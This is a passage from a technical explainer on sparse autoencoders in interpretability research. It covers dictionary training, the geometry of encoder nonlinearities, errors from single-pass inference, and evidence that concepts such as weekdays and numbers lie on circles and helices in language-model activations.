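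An atom revived this way may represent a rare concept that the dictionary had missed, but it may also fit other things left in the residual, such as noise or the remains of concepts that are not directions. A low number of dead atoms therefore means that training uses nearly all of the dictionary, but not that it has recovered the right one.

### Training at realistic sizes

Bussmann and colleagues' runs on GPT-2 Small are a good example of a medium-sized setup. Each activation has 768 entries. One of their dictionaries has 12,288 atoms, or 16 per dimension, so the encoder and decoder together have about 19 million weights. With k = 32, fewer than 0.3% of the atoms are active at a time. They trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 on a billion tokens of web text, in batches of 4,096, which makes about 244,000 updates.

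Gao and colleagues give a fuller recipe, which others can use at many sizes:

1. Subtract the average of each activation's entries from every entry, and scale the result to length 1.
2. Set the decoder bias to the geometric median of a sample of activations. This is the point with the smallest total distance to them.
3. Give the atoms random directions and length 1, and point the encoder weights in the same directions.
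4. Train with Adam on the reconstruction error plus the auxiliary loss, keeping the atoms at length 1.
5. Keep a running average of the weights during training, which makes the result less sensitive to the learning rate.

They trained their 16-million-atom dictionary on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. An older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, gives the same autoencoder a score of 98.2%. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on that measure, because setting the activations to zero does so much damage.

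*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) trains a dictionary of 1,024 atoms on 256-dimensional activations from a network that designs molecules. Instead of using an auxiliary loss, it periodically restarts inactive atoms, up to 2% of the dictionary each time. With k = 64, it allows one active atom for every four dimensions, compared with one for every 24 in the GPT-2 example, so its sparsity assumption is much less demanding.

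### The geometry each nonlinearity favours

The choice of nonlinearity affects reconstruction and convenience. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that it also affects which concepts an autoencoder can find.

They describe the nonlinearity as a projection, which moves the pre-activations to the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. For the ReLU, the set contains every code without negative entries, so (1.75, −0.90, −1.60) moves to (1.75, 0, 0), as before. TopK's set contains only the nonnegative codes with at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU isn't a single projection, but it is the sum of a ReLU shifted by θ and θ times a step function, which adds θ back to the active entries. The step function is a projection onto codes made of zeros and ones.

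The nonlinearity determines the shape of an atom's receptive field, which is the set of activations that make it active. A ReLU or JumpReLU atom is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a fixed threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For such an atom to respond to one concept and nothing else, the concept must be linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates the activations that contain it from all the others.

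A TopK atom is active when its pre-activation is among the k largest. If the encoder has no bias of its own, doubling an activation's distance from b_dec without changing its direction doubles all the pre-activations and leaves their ranking unchanged. Only the direction from b_dec determines which atoms are active, so TopK suits concepts that lie at different angles. Because k is fixed, it also suits concepts that all need the same number of atoms.

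Hindupur and colleagues tested the first prediction on artificial two-dimensional data. They placed six clusters of points around the origin at 60-degree intervals, alternately at distances of 1 and 3, and treated each cluster as a concept. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so any straight line with an inner cluster on one side also has at least one outer cluster on that side. A straight line can therefore separate any outer cluster from the other five, but not an inner one.

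They trained autoencoders with 128 atoms and used an F1 score to measure how well the best atoms matched each cluster. The score combines the share of an atom's activity that falls on the cluster with the share of the cluster the atom covers, and 1 is perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached 1 for an outer cluster and at most 0.5 for an inner one, as predicted. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, though its best atom captured the outer cluster quite well. Since all six clusters lie at different angles, the theory suggests TopK should have done better. SpaDE, their own alternative, compares activations with learned points instead of directions and scored 1 on both.

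The second experiment varied the number of dimensions a concept needs. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions respectively but had the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of directions the cluster varied in. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the number of active atoms adapted at least partly to the cluster. This supports the complaint that a single k can't suit every activation.

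Both datasets differ from the sparse sums that autoencoders are meant to decompose, because each point belongs to exactly one cluster and concepts never combine. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation. Separation is also unusually hard in two dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, a cluster is much less likely to lie between others, so a flat boundary can isolate more concepts.

Two further experiments used trained networks. The first used a small language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well, and the best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms matched some parts of speech better than others. The second used the vision model DINOv2 and images from ten classes. SpaDE's best atoms again matched the classes most closely, with perfect scores for a few, such as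 French horns and petrol pumps.

The vision result is weaker evidence about concept recovery than it seems. The autoencoders had only 200 atoms for activations with 768 entries, so their dictionaries weren't overcomplete. The score is also higher for atoms that match a whole class of images. An atom for dogs' ears would score badly because most patches in a dog picture don't show an ear, even though "ear" is a good concept.

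In a shorter account, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues write that an atom will never activate for a concept outside the geometric limits of its encoder. Their experiments support a weaker claim, since ReLU atoms did respond to the inner clusters but also responded to other clusters. A geometric mismatch is therefore more likely to produce atoms with mixed meanings than atoms that fail to activate for the concept.

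### Nonnegative codes and cones

All the nonlinearities above produce nonnegative codes, so each reconstruction is b_dec plus a sum of nonnegative multiples of the atoms. The possible reconstructions form a cone with its tip at b_dec, as Bhalla and colleagues note for the case without a bias. When at most k atoms are active, each reconstruction lies in the smaller cone spanned by its active atoms.

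Because coefficients can't be negative, one atom can cover only one side of a direction. Reaching every point of a plane through b_dec therefore takes at least three atoms, whereas two would be enough if coefficients could be negative. A concept that lies on a circle around b_dec also needs at least three.

Zhu and colleagues argue that nonnegative codes split a concept with two poles, such as male and female, into two atoms, or lose one of the poles. Their alternative, AbsTopK, is the signed version of TopK that Nelson and colleagues also used. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one of its atoms had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman". Across four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU and did better on tests of detecting concepts and steering the model's output.

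Opposite directions can also belong to two unrelated concepts, as they did in the smallest example of superposition. A signed code would represent both concepts with a single atom, whose coefficient is positive for one and negative for the other. A nonnegative code would give each concept its own atom, which is correct in that case. You can't tell from reconstruction error which code is right, because both can reproduce the activations equally well.

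## Errors from inferring the code in a single pass

An encoder can return the wrong code even when the dictionary is exactly right. For example, if two atoms d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (½, √3/2) have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the activation equals d1, the correct code is (1, 0). An encoder whose weights are the transposed dictionary computes the inner products of the activation with each atom, so without a bias it returns (1, 0.5), which wrongly includes the second concept. A bias of −0.5 on both outputs removes this error but also halves the first coefficient, giving (0.5, 0).

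A second inference step would correct this. Since the support is now right, refitting the remaining coefficient by least squares raises it from 0.5 to 1. Iterative soft thresholding can also find the right support with a much smaller bias. Each round computes

z ← ReLU(Dᵀx + (I − DᵀD)z − λ/2),

which is the update from the previous section with its terms rearranged (I is the identity matrix). Through the middle term, active atoms suppress the atoms they overlap with. With λ/2 = 0.1, the first round gives (0.9, 0.4). In the next round, the first atom lowers the second one's value by 0.45, which takes it below the threshold, and the code becomes (0.7, 0). Further rounds converge on (0.9, 0), where the only remaining error is the usual L1 shrinkage.

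A threshold on each inner product can't replace this correction, because the activation 0.5d2 also has an inner product of 0.5 with the second atom. That value alone can't be used to tell whether the second concept is weakly present or absent.

With only two atoms, training could solve the problem by learning encoder weights that differ from the transposed dictionary. The weights (1, −1/√3) and (0, 2/√3) return the right code for every nonnegative combination of d1 and d2. Such weights exist because there are as many dimensions as atoms, which is never true of an overcomplete dictionary.

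### Why no single-pass encoder is always exact

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code an encoder predicts for an activation and the best code sparse inference could find for it. Mencattini and colleagues note that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the standard encoder, a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, is not expressive enough.

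Their theorem assumes that up to k concepts can be active at once, with k at least 2, and that there are fewer dimensions than concepts. It also assumes that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property (RIP) and that n is at least about k log(m/k). These last two conditions ensure that a better method could recover the codes. The proof is short:

1. Let A = WD, the m × m matrix that turns a true code into pre-activations. Its rank is at most n, because the activation in between has only n entries.
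2. Suppose only concept i is present, with strength 1. For the predicted code to be right, Aᵢᵢ must be 1, and the other entries in that column must be zero or negative.
3. Add concept j with strength 1. The pre-activation for concept i is now 1 + Aᵢⱼ, but it must still equal 1, so Aᵢⱼ is zero.
4. Repeating this for every pair makes A the identity matrix, which has rank m. Since m is larger than n, this is a contradiction.

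The written proof leaves out the encoder bias, though O'Neill and Klindt say that the result extends to encoders with one. The same steps work for TopK and JumpReLU, because neither changes the coefficients it keeps. The theorem only rules out an encoder that gets the coefficients exactly right for every possible code. It doesn't show that the errors are large, or that TopK must choose the wrong atoms.

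The proof also requires every pair of concepts to occur together. If some pairs never do, an encoder can be perfect on its training data and fail when one of those pairs appears. Suppose four atoms point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, so that they sum to zero. An encoder can then have weights that produce the pre-activations z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₄, z₃ − z₁ and z₄ − z₂, where z is the true code. This encoder is exact when concepts 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1 occur together. But if concepts 1 and 3 occur together with equal strength, every pre-activation is zero and the code is empty. Minimising L1 over nonnegative codes recovers both concepts, whether or not they have ever appeared together.

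### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

To measure the gap, O'Neill and Klindt made artificial activations from 16 concepts in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored the codes by the average correlation between each concept's true values and the coefficients of its matched atom. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising each code separately scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the rest.

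They also trained both encoders on activations from GPT-2 Small, with about 40 active atoms. The encoder with a hidden layer left 5.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the other encoder, and its atoms were about as easy to describe. This only partly answers Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger algorithm might extract information the language model can't use.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries learned by alternating between dictionary updates and FISTA, a version of iterative soft thresholding that uses momentum to converge faster. The test used 100 concepts, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions. With 1,000 activations, the alternating method's codes reached a correlation of about 0.98 with the true values, up from about 0.5 with less data. The SAEs did not close the gap however much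 training data they had.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the SAEs' dictionaries and replaced only the encoders with FISTA. This barely improved the codes, because many atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. With the true dictionary, FISTA stayed nearly perfect even with 10,000 concepts. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Their own method of learning a dictionary also fails on large problems, and its correlation dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts.

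This seems to contradict O'Neill and Klindt, but Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) largely reconcile the two results in *Beyond SAEs*. They trained SAEs on artificial 768-dimensional activations with about 60 active concepts, then froze the dictionaries and optimised each code with FISTA. The table shows, before and after this optimisation, how closely the atoms matched the true directions (average cosine similarity) and how well the codes matched the true values (average correlation).

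| Atoms | ReLU: atoms | ReLU: codes | TopK: atoms | TopK: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 → 0.962 | 0.810 | 0.611 → 0.669 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 → 0.672 | 0.227 | 0.048 → 0.048 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.181 | 0.023 → 0.023 |

Optimising the codes helps a great deal when the dictionary is nearly right but hardly at all when it is wrong. In the bottom row, optimisation raised the share of variance that TopK explained from 40.0% to 42.3% but brought the codes no closer to the true ones.

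The encoder may still be partly responsible for the wrong dictionaries, because each dictionary update depends on the codes the encoder predicts. In the two-atom example, the code (1, 0.5) leaves a residual of −0.5d2. The update therefore turns d1 away from d2, even though both atoms were already correct.

### Optimising every code during training

Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), removes the encoder from training altogether. For each batch of activations, it does the following:

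1. Find a nonnegative code for each activation by minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty, starting from zero. In their timing tests, this takes 30 rounds of FISTA.
2. Keep the atoms that are active and refit their coefficients without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage. This takes another five rounds.
3. For each active atom, find the most similar atom that is active on the same activation. If their cosine similarity exceeds a set margin, add a penalty that grows with the excess. Similar atoms that are never active together incur no penalty.
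4. Hold the codes fixed, and adjust the dictionary and decoder bias to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty.
5. Rescale every atom to length 1.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL and six types of SAE in 16 artificial settings, each with a million activations. The settings combined the four dictionary sizes in the table with four levels of imbalance in how common the concepts were, from all equally common to a few very common and many rare. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16, while the SAEs got much worse as the dictionary grew and the imbalance increased.

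These results are impressive, but the data suit the method because they are noiseless nonnegative sums of random directions. The settings also allow a comparison that is rarely possible, between agreement across runs and actual recovery. Across methods and settings, the two had a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Agreement is therefore a useful guide to correctness, at least when activations really are sparse sums.

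Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on real activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, giving 36 configurations across the four models. ConSDL's dictionaries agreed across seeds 17.6% more than the SAE average, and its codes agreed 35.9% more. Compared with the strongest SAE on each measure, the gains were only 1.9% and 13.3%. I think the improvement in the codes matters more, because an SAE that picks atoms by matching pursuit already produces dictionaries that are almost as consistent.

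Refitting and the similarity penalty both mattered. On Pythia with 12,288 atoms, optimising the codes without either left 9,767 atoms dead, and the dictionaries had an average agreement of 0.29. Refitting revived all the dead atoms and raised the agreement to 0.84, but 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates. Adding the similarity penalty removed all the near-duplicates and lowered the agreement slightly, to 0.81. These results may also help explain why Barin-Pacela and colleagues' method, which has neither refitting nor this penalty, struggled with large dictionaries.

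Nelson and colleagues found that their multistep encoder reduced agreement on real activations, so more inference steps alone don't guarantee consistent dictionaries. ConSDL's agreement was also much lower on real activations than on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, be more imbalanced, or not be sparse sums of fixed directions.

### Two-sided concepts

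ConSDL still restricts codes to nonnegative values, and optimisation cannot remove the effects of that restriction. Like a ReLU autoencoder, it needs two opposite atoms to represent a concept with two poles, whereas AbsTopK can use one atom with a positive or negative coefficient.

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a fraction p of the concepts in a nonnegative dictionary form opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many atoms. Their signed encoder sets coefficients to zero inside a learned band and allows either sign outside it. This adds three parameters per atom, so with 2,048 dimensions it reduces the total number of parameters once about 0.3% of concepts form such pairs.

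They tested the idea on activations from three places in each of two language models. With 16,384 atoms, their autoencoder explained about as much variance as a nonnegative one with 32,768, and sometimes more. It also reduced the share of dead atoms by 35 to 82 percentage points.

In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues could rarely name an opposition between a signed atom's positive and negative sides, so the savings may come largely from packing unrelated concepts into the same atom. Their interventions gave more support to signed atoms. Pushing one atom's coefficient up or down had opposite effects on the model, while pairs of supposedly opposite nonnegative atoms did not produce opposite effects.

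The benefit for reconstruction is also uncertain. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced the reconstruction error by 30–40% on artificial data whose true coefficients had both signs. On Pythia and DINOv2, the switch increased the error, which conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results. Nelson and colleagues suspect that differences in the training procedure explain the conflict.

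### Atoms that match a concept but never respond to it

The sign restriction can also mislead researchers who judge recovery by comparing directions. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network that represented 22 artificial concepts in eight dimensions, then trained SAEs with 128 atoms on its activations. Bal matched each concept to the atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity and counted the concept as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. By this measure, the better SAE recovered all 22 concepts.

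Bal then presented each concept alone in 500 activations. Two of the matched atoms never became active, although their absolute cosine similarities were above 0.999. Bal calls these matches causally inert, because switching off an atom that is already at zero has no effect on the output.

This happened because the SAE had learned a single atom for each of two pairs of concepts, and the concepts in each pair pointed in opposite directions. One atom was active whenever concept 1 was present but never for concept 8, the other concept in the pair. Making the atom's coefficient negative did increase concept 8 in the network's output, so you could use the atom to steer that concept but not to detect it. "Inert" is therefore too strong. Much of the problem would also disappear if the matching kept the sign of the cosine similarity, since a similarity of −0.9997 is not a match when coefficients can't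 be negative.

Encoder errors can also occur when the sign is right. In a deliberately poor SAE (k = 13), 17 of the 22 matched atoms never responded. The paper's abstract describes these as recovered concepts, but only one of the 17 had a similarity above 0.90. Bal attributes the lack of response to TopK selection, which atoms can lose to others even when they point in the right direction. In a repeat under stricter numerical settings, 18 concepts met the threshold and three of their atoms were inert, all because of opposite pairs.

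Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, estimating each concept's direction from contrasting prompts and lowering the matching threshold to 0.5. Only seven of 83 concepts met the threshold, and the matched atom for one of them never became active. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models. Still, the check takes little compute, since it only requires encoding examples that contain the concept and seeing whether the atom becomes active.

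### What better codes cost

Each round of FISTA multiplies by the dictionary and its transpose, so running time grows with both the number of rounds and the number of atoms. For Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms, Choi and colleagues measured 8.22 microseconds per token for ConSDL and 0.14 for a ReLU encoder. Training took 10.45 microseconds per token for ConSDL and 0.97 for the ReLU encoder. At those speeds, training on their 500 million tokens would take about an hour and a half with ConSDL and eight minutes with the ReLU encoder, excluding the time to run the language model.

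An option that takes less compute is to train a normal SAE and improve its codes only when accuracy matters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tried this on Pythia-70M with 4,096 atoms and k = 64. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the length of the reconstruction error from 36.5% to 27.9% of the activation's length, but made encoding about 11,000 times slower.

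Much of that computation comes from choosing the atoms one at a time. Mendoza-Smith also varied how many atoms the algorithm adds before each refit, and tested an SAE whose atoms have only seven non-zero entries each, so that the inner products take much less computation.

| Method | Relative error | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.570 | 1× |
| 64 atoms at once | 0.546 | 2.6× |
| 16 at a time | 0.489 | 8.4× |
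| 4 at a time | 0.465 | 33× |
| 1 at a time | 0.458 | 135× |

Choosing all 64 atoms at once and refitting their coefficients gives about a fifth of the total improvement. The rest comes from updating the residual before choosing more atoms. Adding four atoms at a time keeps nearly all of the improvement with a quarter of the computation needed to add them one at a time.

Learned iterative encoders are another compromise. LISTA, introduced by Gregor and LeCun in 2010, runs a small fixed number of soft-thresholding rounds, but learns the matrices and thresholds from data instead of calculating them from the dictionary. A few learned rounds can then replace many exact ones. But the learned rounds depend on the training data, so on new combinations of concepts they could make errors that full optimisation would avoid.

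The benefits on practical tasks have so far been small. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 95.8% from their sparse codes, 94.6% from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% from the raw activations. When Choi and colleagues tried to detect concepts from a single atom, ConSDL was better than the SAEs on CLIP but only about as good as the best of them on the other three models. For quick searches through large amounts of text, I would keep the ordinary encoder. The extra computation is easier to justify when training a dictionary that people will reuse, because improving the codes afterwards can't repair atoms that point in the wrong directions. But Choi and colleagues have only tested this on small models, so we don't yet know whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters or for much larger dictionaries.

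## Evidence that some concepts lie on curves and surfaces

Better encoders made dictionaries agree far more on artificial activations than on real ones, and one suspected reason is that some real concepts are not directions. Days of the week are the standard example. A network could space the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4 degrees further round. The days would then lie in a plane, but no direction in that plane would give values that follow the order of the week. From Monday to Sunday, the inner products with Monday's direction are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62, so this direction cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Other directions can give all seven days different values, but these rise along one side of the circle and fall along the other.

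The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates you need to locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. These are 1 and 2 for a circle, 1 and 3 for a coiled spring, and 2 and 3 for the surface of a ball. Researchers loosely call such curves and surfaces manifolds. Both dimensions are 1 for a concept that is a single direction.

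### Weekdays and months on circles

A plane could also hold two separate one-dimensional concepts, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a representation needs several dimensions. A representation is reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, such as a place's latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle fits neither case, because its horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one up to sign and both are non-zero at almost every point.

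To search for such representations, they grouped SAE atoms with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction. In GPT-2 Small, the groups for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

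To test causation, they used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a circle to the activations at the word "Monday", moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

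A model can represent weekdays on a circle without this helping it do weekday arithmetic. GPT-2 has such a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and guessing would give 7 on average.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers seem to need both a line and circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with these coefficients:

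a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one value of T, the numbers lie on an ordinary helix. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at the same angle, because the angle depends only on the last digit. The full list has nine coefficients, one of which, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number. The intrinsic dimension is still 1, because a alone determines all nine coefficients.

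They tested the fit by running a model on one sum, such as 20 + 5, and replacing the activation for 20 with the helix's prediction for another number, such as 31. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new correct answer. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability.) The table compares the largest average rise at any layer for the helix, the real activation for the new number, nine principal components of it, and a polynomial fit.

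| Task | Real activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix works very well for addition and subtraction. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed it from the activations, performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the entire activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not have this causal role. But the helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations probably contain further structure that it doesn't capture.

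"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers as helices, and argues that the models add by rotating these helices, like the hands of a clock. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers being added into the helix for the answer.

A model may store weekdays on a circle without using that circle to calculate with them. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition that it uses for numbers, and converts the sum back to a circle only in late layers. The same 28 neurons perform the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. This is compatible with the experiment by Engels and colleagues, because moving the starting day around its circle changes the input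 to the sum, however the model then adds.

### Counting the characters in a line

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to keep track of how many characters have appeared since the last break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages followed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, and its embedding dimension is roughly 6.

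A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, had an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect). A probe can score this well on a curve that advances steadily along some direction, so the score isn't strong evidence that the concept is a single direction. For example, you can measure height along the axis of a spiral staircase without detecting that the staircase turns. For this kind of reason, Shi and colleagues put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence.

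Gurnee and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. Setting the six-dimensional subspace to zero substantially damaged predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second test, each line could hold 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break or "aluminum", even when they edited only the six-dimensional subspace.

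The curve makes the count easier to use because it can keep the activations similar in length and still separate the counts. On a straight line with equal spacing, the activation for 150 characters would have to be far longer than the one for 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. The model can also rotate the curve. One of its attention heads, components that compare different positions in the text, rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is therefore strongest just before the line runs out. The rotation raises the maximum cosine similarity between a count and a line width from about 0.25 to nearly 1.

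The finding may not be specific to Claude. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes open-model SAE atoms whose activity rises and then falls as position in the line increases.

### Why a network might bend a concept

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general account of these shapes. It defines a concept as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. Its first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space, which changes continuously with the value. If so, the directions must form a shape that is connected in the same way as the concept's values, so a cyclic concept gives a loop and a timeline gives an open curve.

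Their second hypothesis links distances. For values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their directions is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so the distance between the directions is

√(2 − 2g(d²)) ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. Straight-line distance in activation space may not be proportional, because a straight line cuts across the curve's bends.

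All of this could hold even if the curve filled no more dimensions than a line or a circle does. Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions of the value with a simple weighted sum. If a layer stores a quantity z between 0 and 1 as a single coordinate, every weighted sum either rises or falls steadily with z, so none can pick out values near the middle. If the layer also stores z², the points (z, z²) form a curve in a plane, and the weighted sum z − z² peaks at z = ½. Storing higher powers of z would take more dimensions and allow more functions. Modell and colleagues treat this as a working hypothesis and did not test whether training produces curves for this reason.

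Their evidence for the link between distances is mixed. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, the order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years. They then measured distance between years by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because GPT-2 was released in 2019. On this scale, a year at the end of the century covers about six times the distance of a year at the beginning, and the correlation between the two distances rose to 0.99. The fit is striking, but it would be stronger evidence if they had chosen the scale in advance. The fit was also good for dates and weaker for colours, although both of those tests used a text-embedding model instead of a language model's internal activations.

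### A survey of Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked for similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including age, temperature, day of the week, colour, year and political bias. For each concept, they wrote a sentence template, filled it with many values, and applied principal component analysis to the activations at layer 19. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface on which hue runs in a circle and lightness is the other coordinate, so the intrinsic dimension is 2.

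They then averaged the activations for each value and moved activations gradually from one average (centroid) to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way. The same happened when the model described temperatures or named colours from their numerical codes.

To describe such activations, Bhalla and colleagues define an additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept i has its own curve or surface Mᵢ in activation space. For a given input, a small set S of concepts is active, each active concept contributes one point pᵢ from its surface, and the activation is the sum of these points:

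x = Σ pᵢ, with i in S and pᵢ in Mᵢ.

The ordinary sparse model is the special case in which every Mᵢ is a ray, the set of nonnegative multiples of one direction dᵢ. Each point is then pᵢ = zᵢdᵢ, and the sum becomes x = Dz, with zᵢ = 0 for inactive concepts. Strictly, the surfaces must be bounded, so each ray needs a maximum length. In the general model, superposition means that the embedding dimensions of all the concepts add up to more than n. For example, 1,000 circles, each spanning two dimensions, need superposition in any space of fewer than 2,000 dimensions.

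A circle also satisfies the ordinary equation if you allow two directions and signed coefficients, since each point equals cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂. Engels and colleagues accept this description, calling the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat space, and non-linear only in the sense that this space has more than one dimension. Circles are therefore consistent with the idea that activations are sums of fixed directions, but they undermine the idea that each direction is a concept. Neither cos θ nor sin θ means anything on its own, the two are strongly dependent, and any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would describe the circle equally well.

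### Smooth pictures and straight paths

Plots of principal components can make a concept look more curved and more compact than it is. Suppose the seven days of the week had nearly orthogonal directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 between neighbouring days and 0 between all others. The first two principal components would still place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order, but would account for only 45% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the same effect with 150 points that form a smooth, rippling curve when projected into a few dimensions. Their own result is less vulnerable to this objection, because six components captured nearly all the variance of the averages. Two-dimensional plots can also hide structure. When Modell and colleagues plotted a third component for Mistral's representations of days and months, the apparent circles turned out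 to weave up and down.

Templates add to the problem because they keep everything except the concept nearly constant. The concept is then bound to dominate the principal components, and its shape might not appear in ordinary text. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked this for weekdays with 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day's name. The activations for any one day scattered widely, typically by 0.65 times the circle's radius. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven clear clusters appeared in the usual order. The surrounding text therefore mostly shifts the whole circle without turning it, as you would expect if the activation is the sum of a weekday part and a context part.

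Steering between neighbouring centroids is also a weak test of curvature. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight path from Wednesday to Thursday is 90% of the radius from the centre, so the path stays close to the circle. We would expect the answer to change smoothly even if the two days had unrelated directions and the intervention faded one out while fading the other in.

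Longer paths are more informative, since the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight paths with paths along a curve fitted through the centroids, again in Llama 3.1 8B. The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

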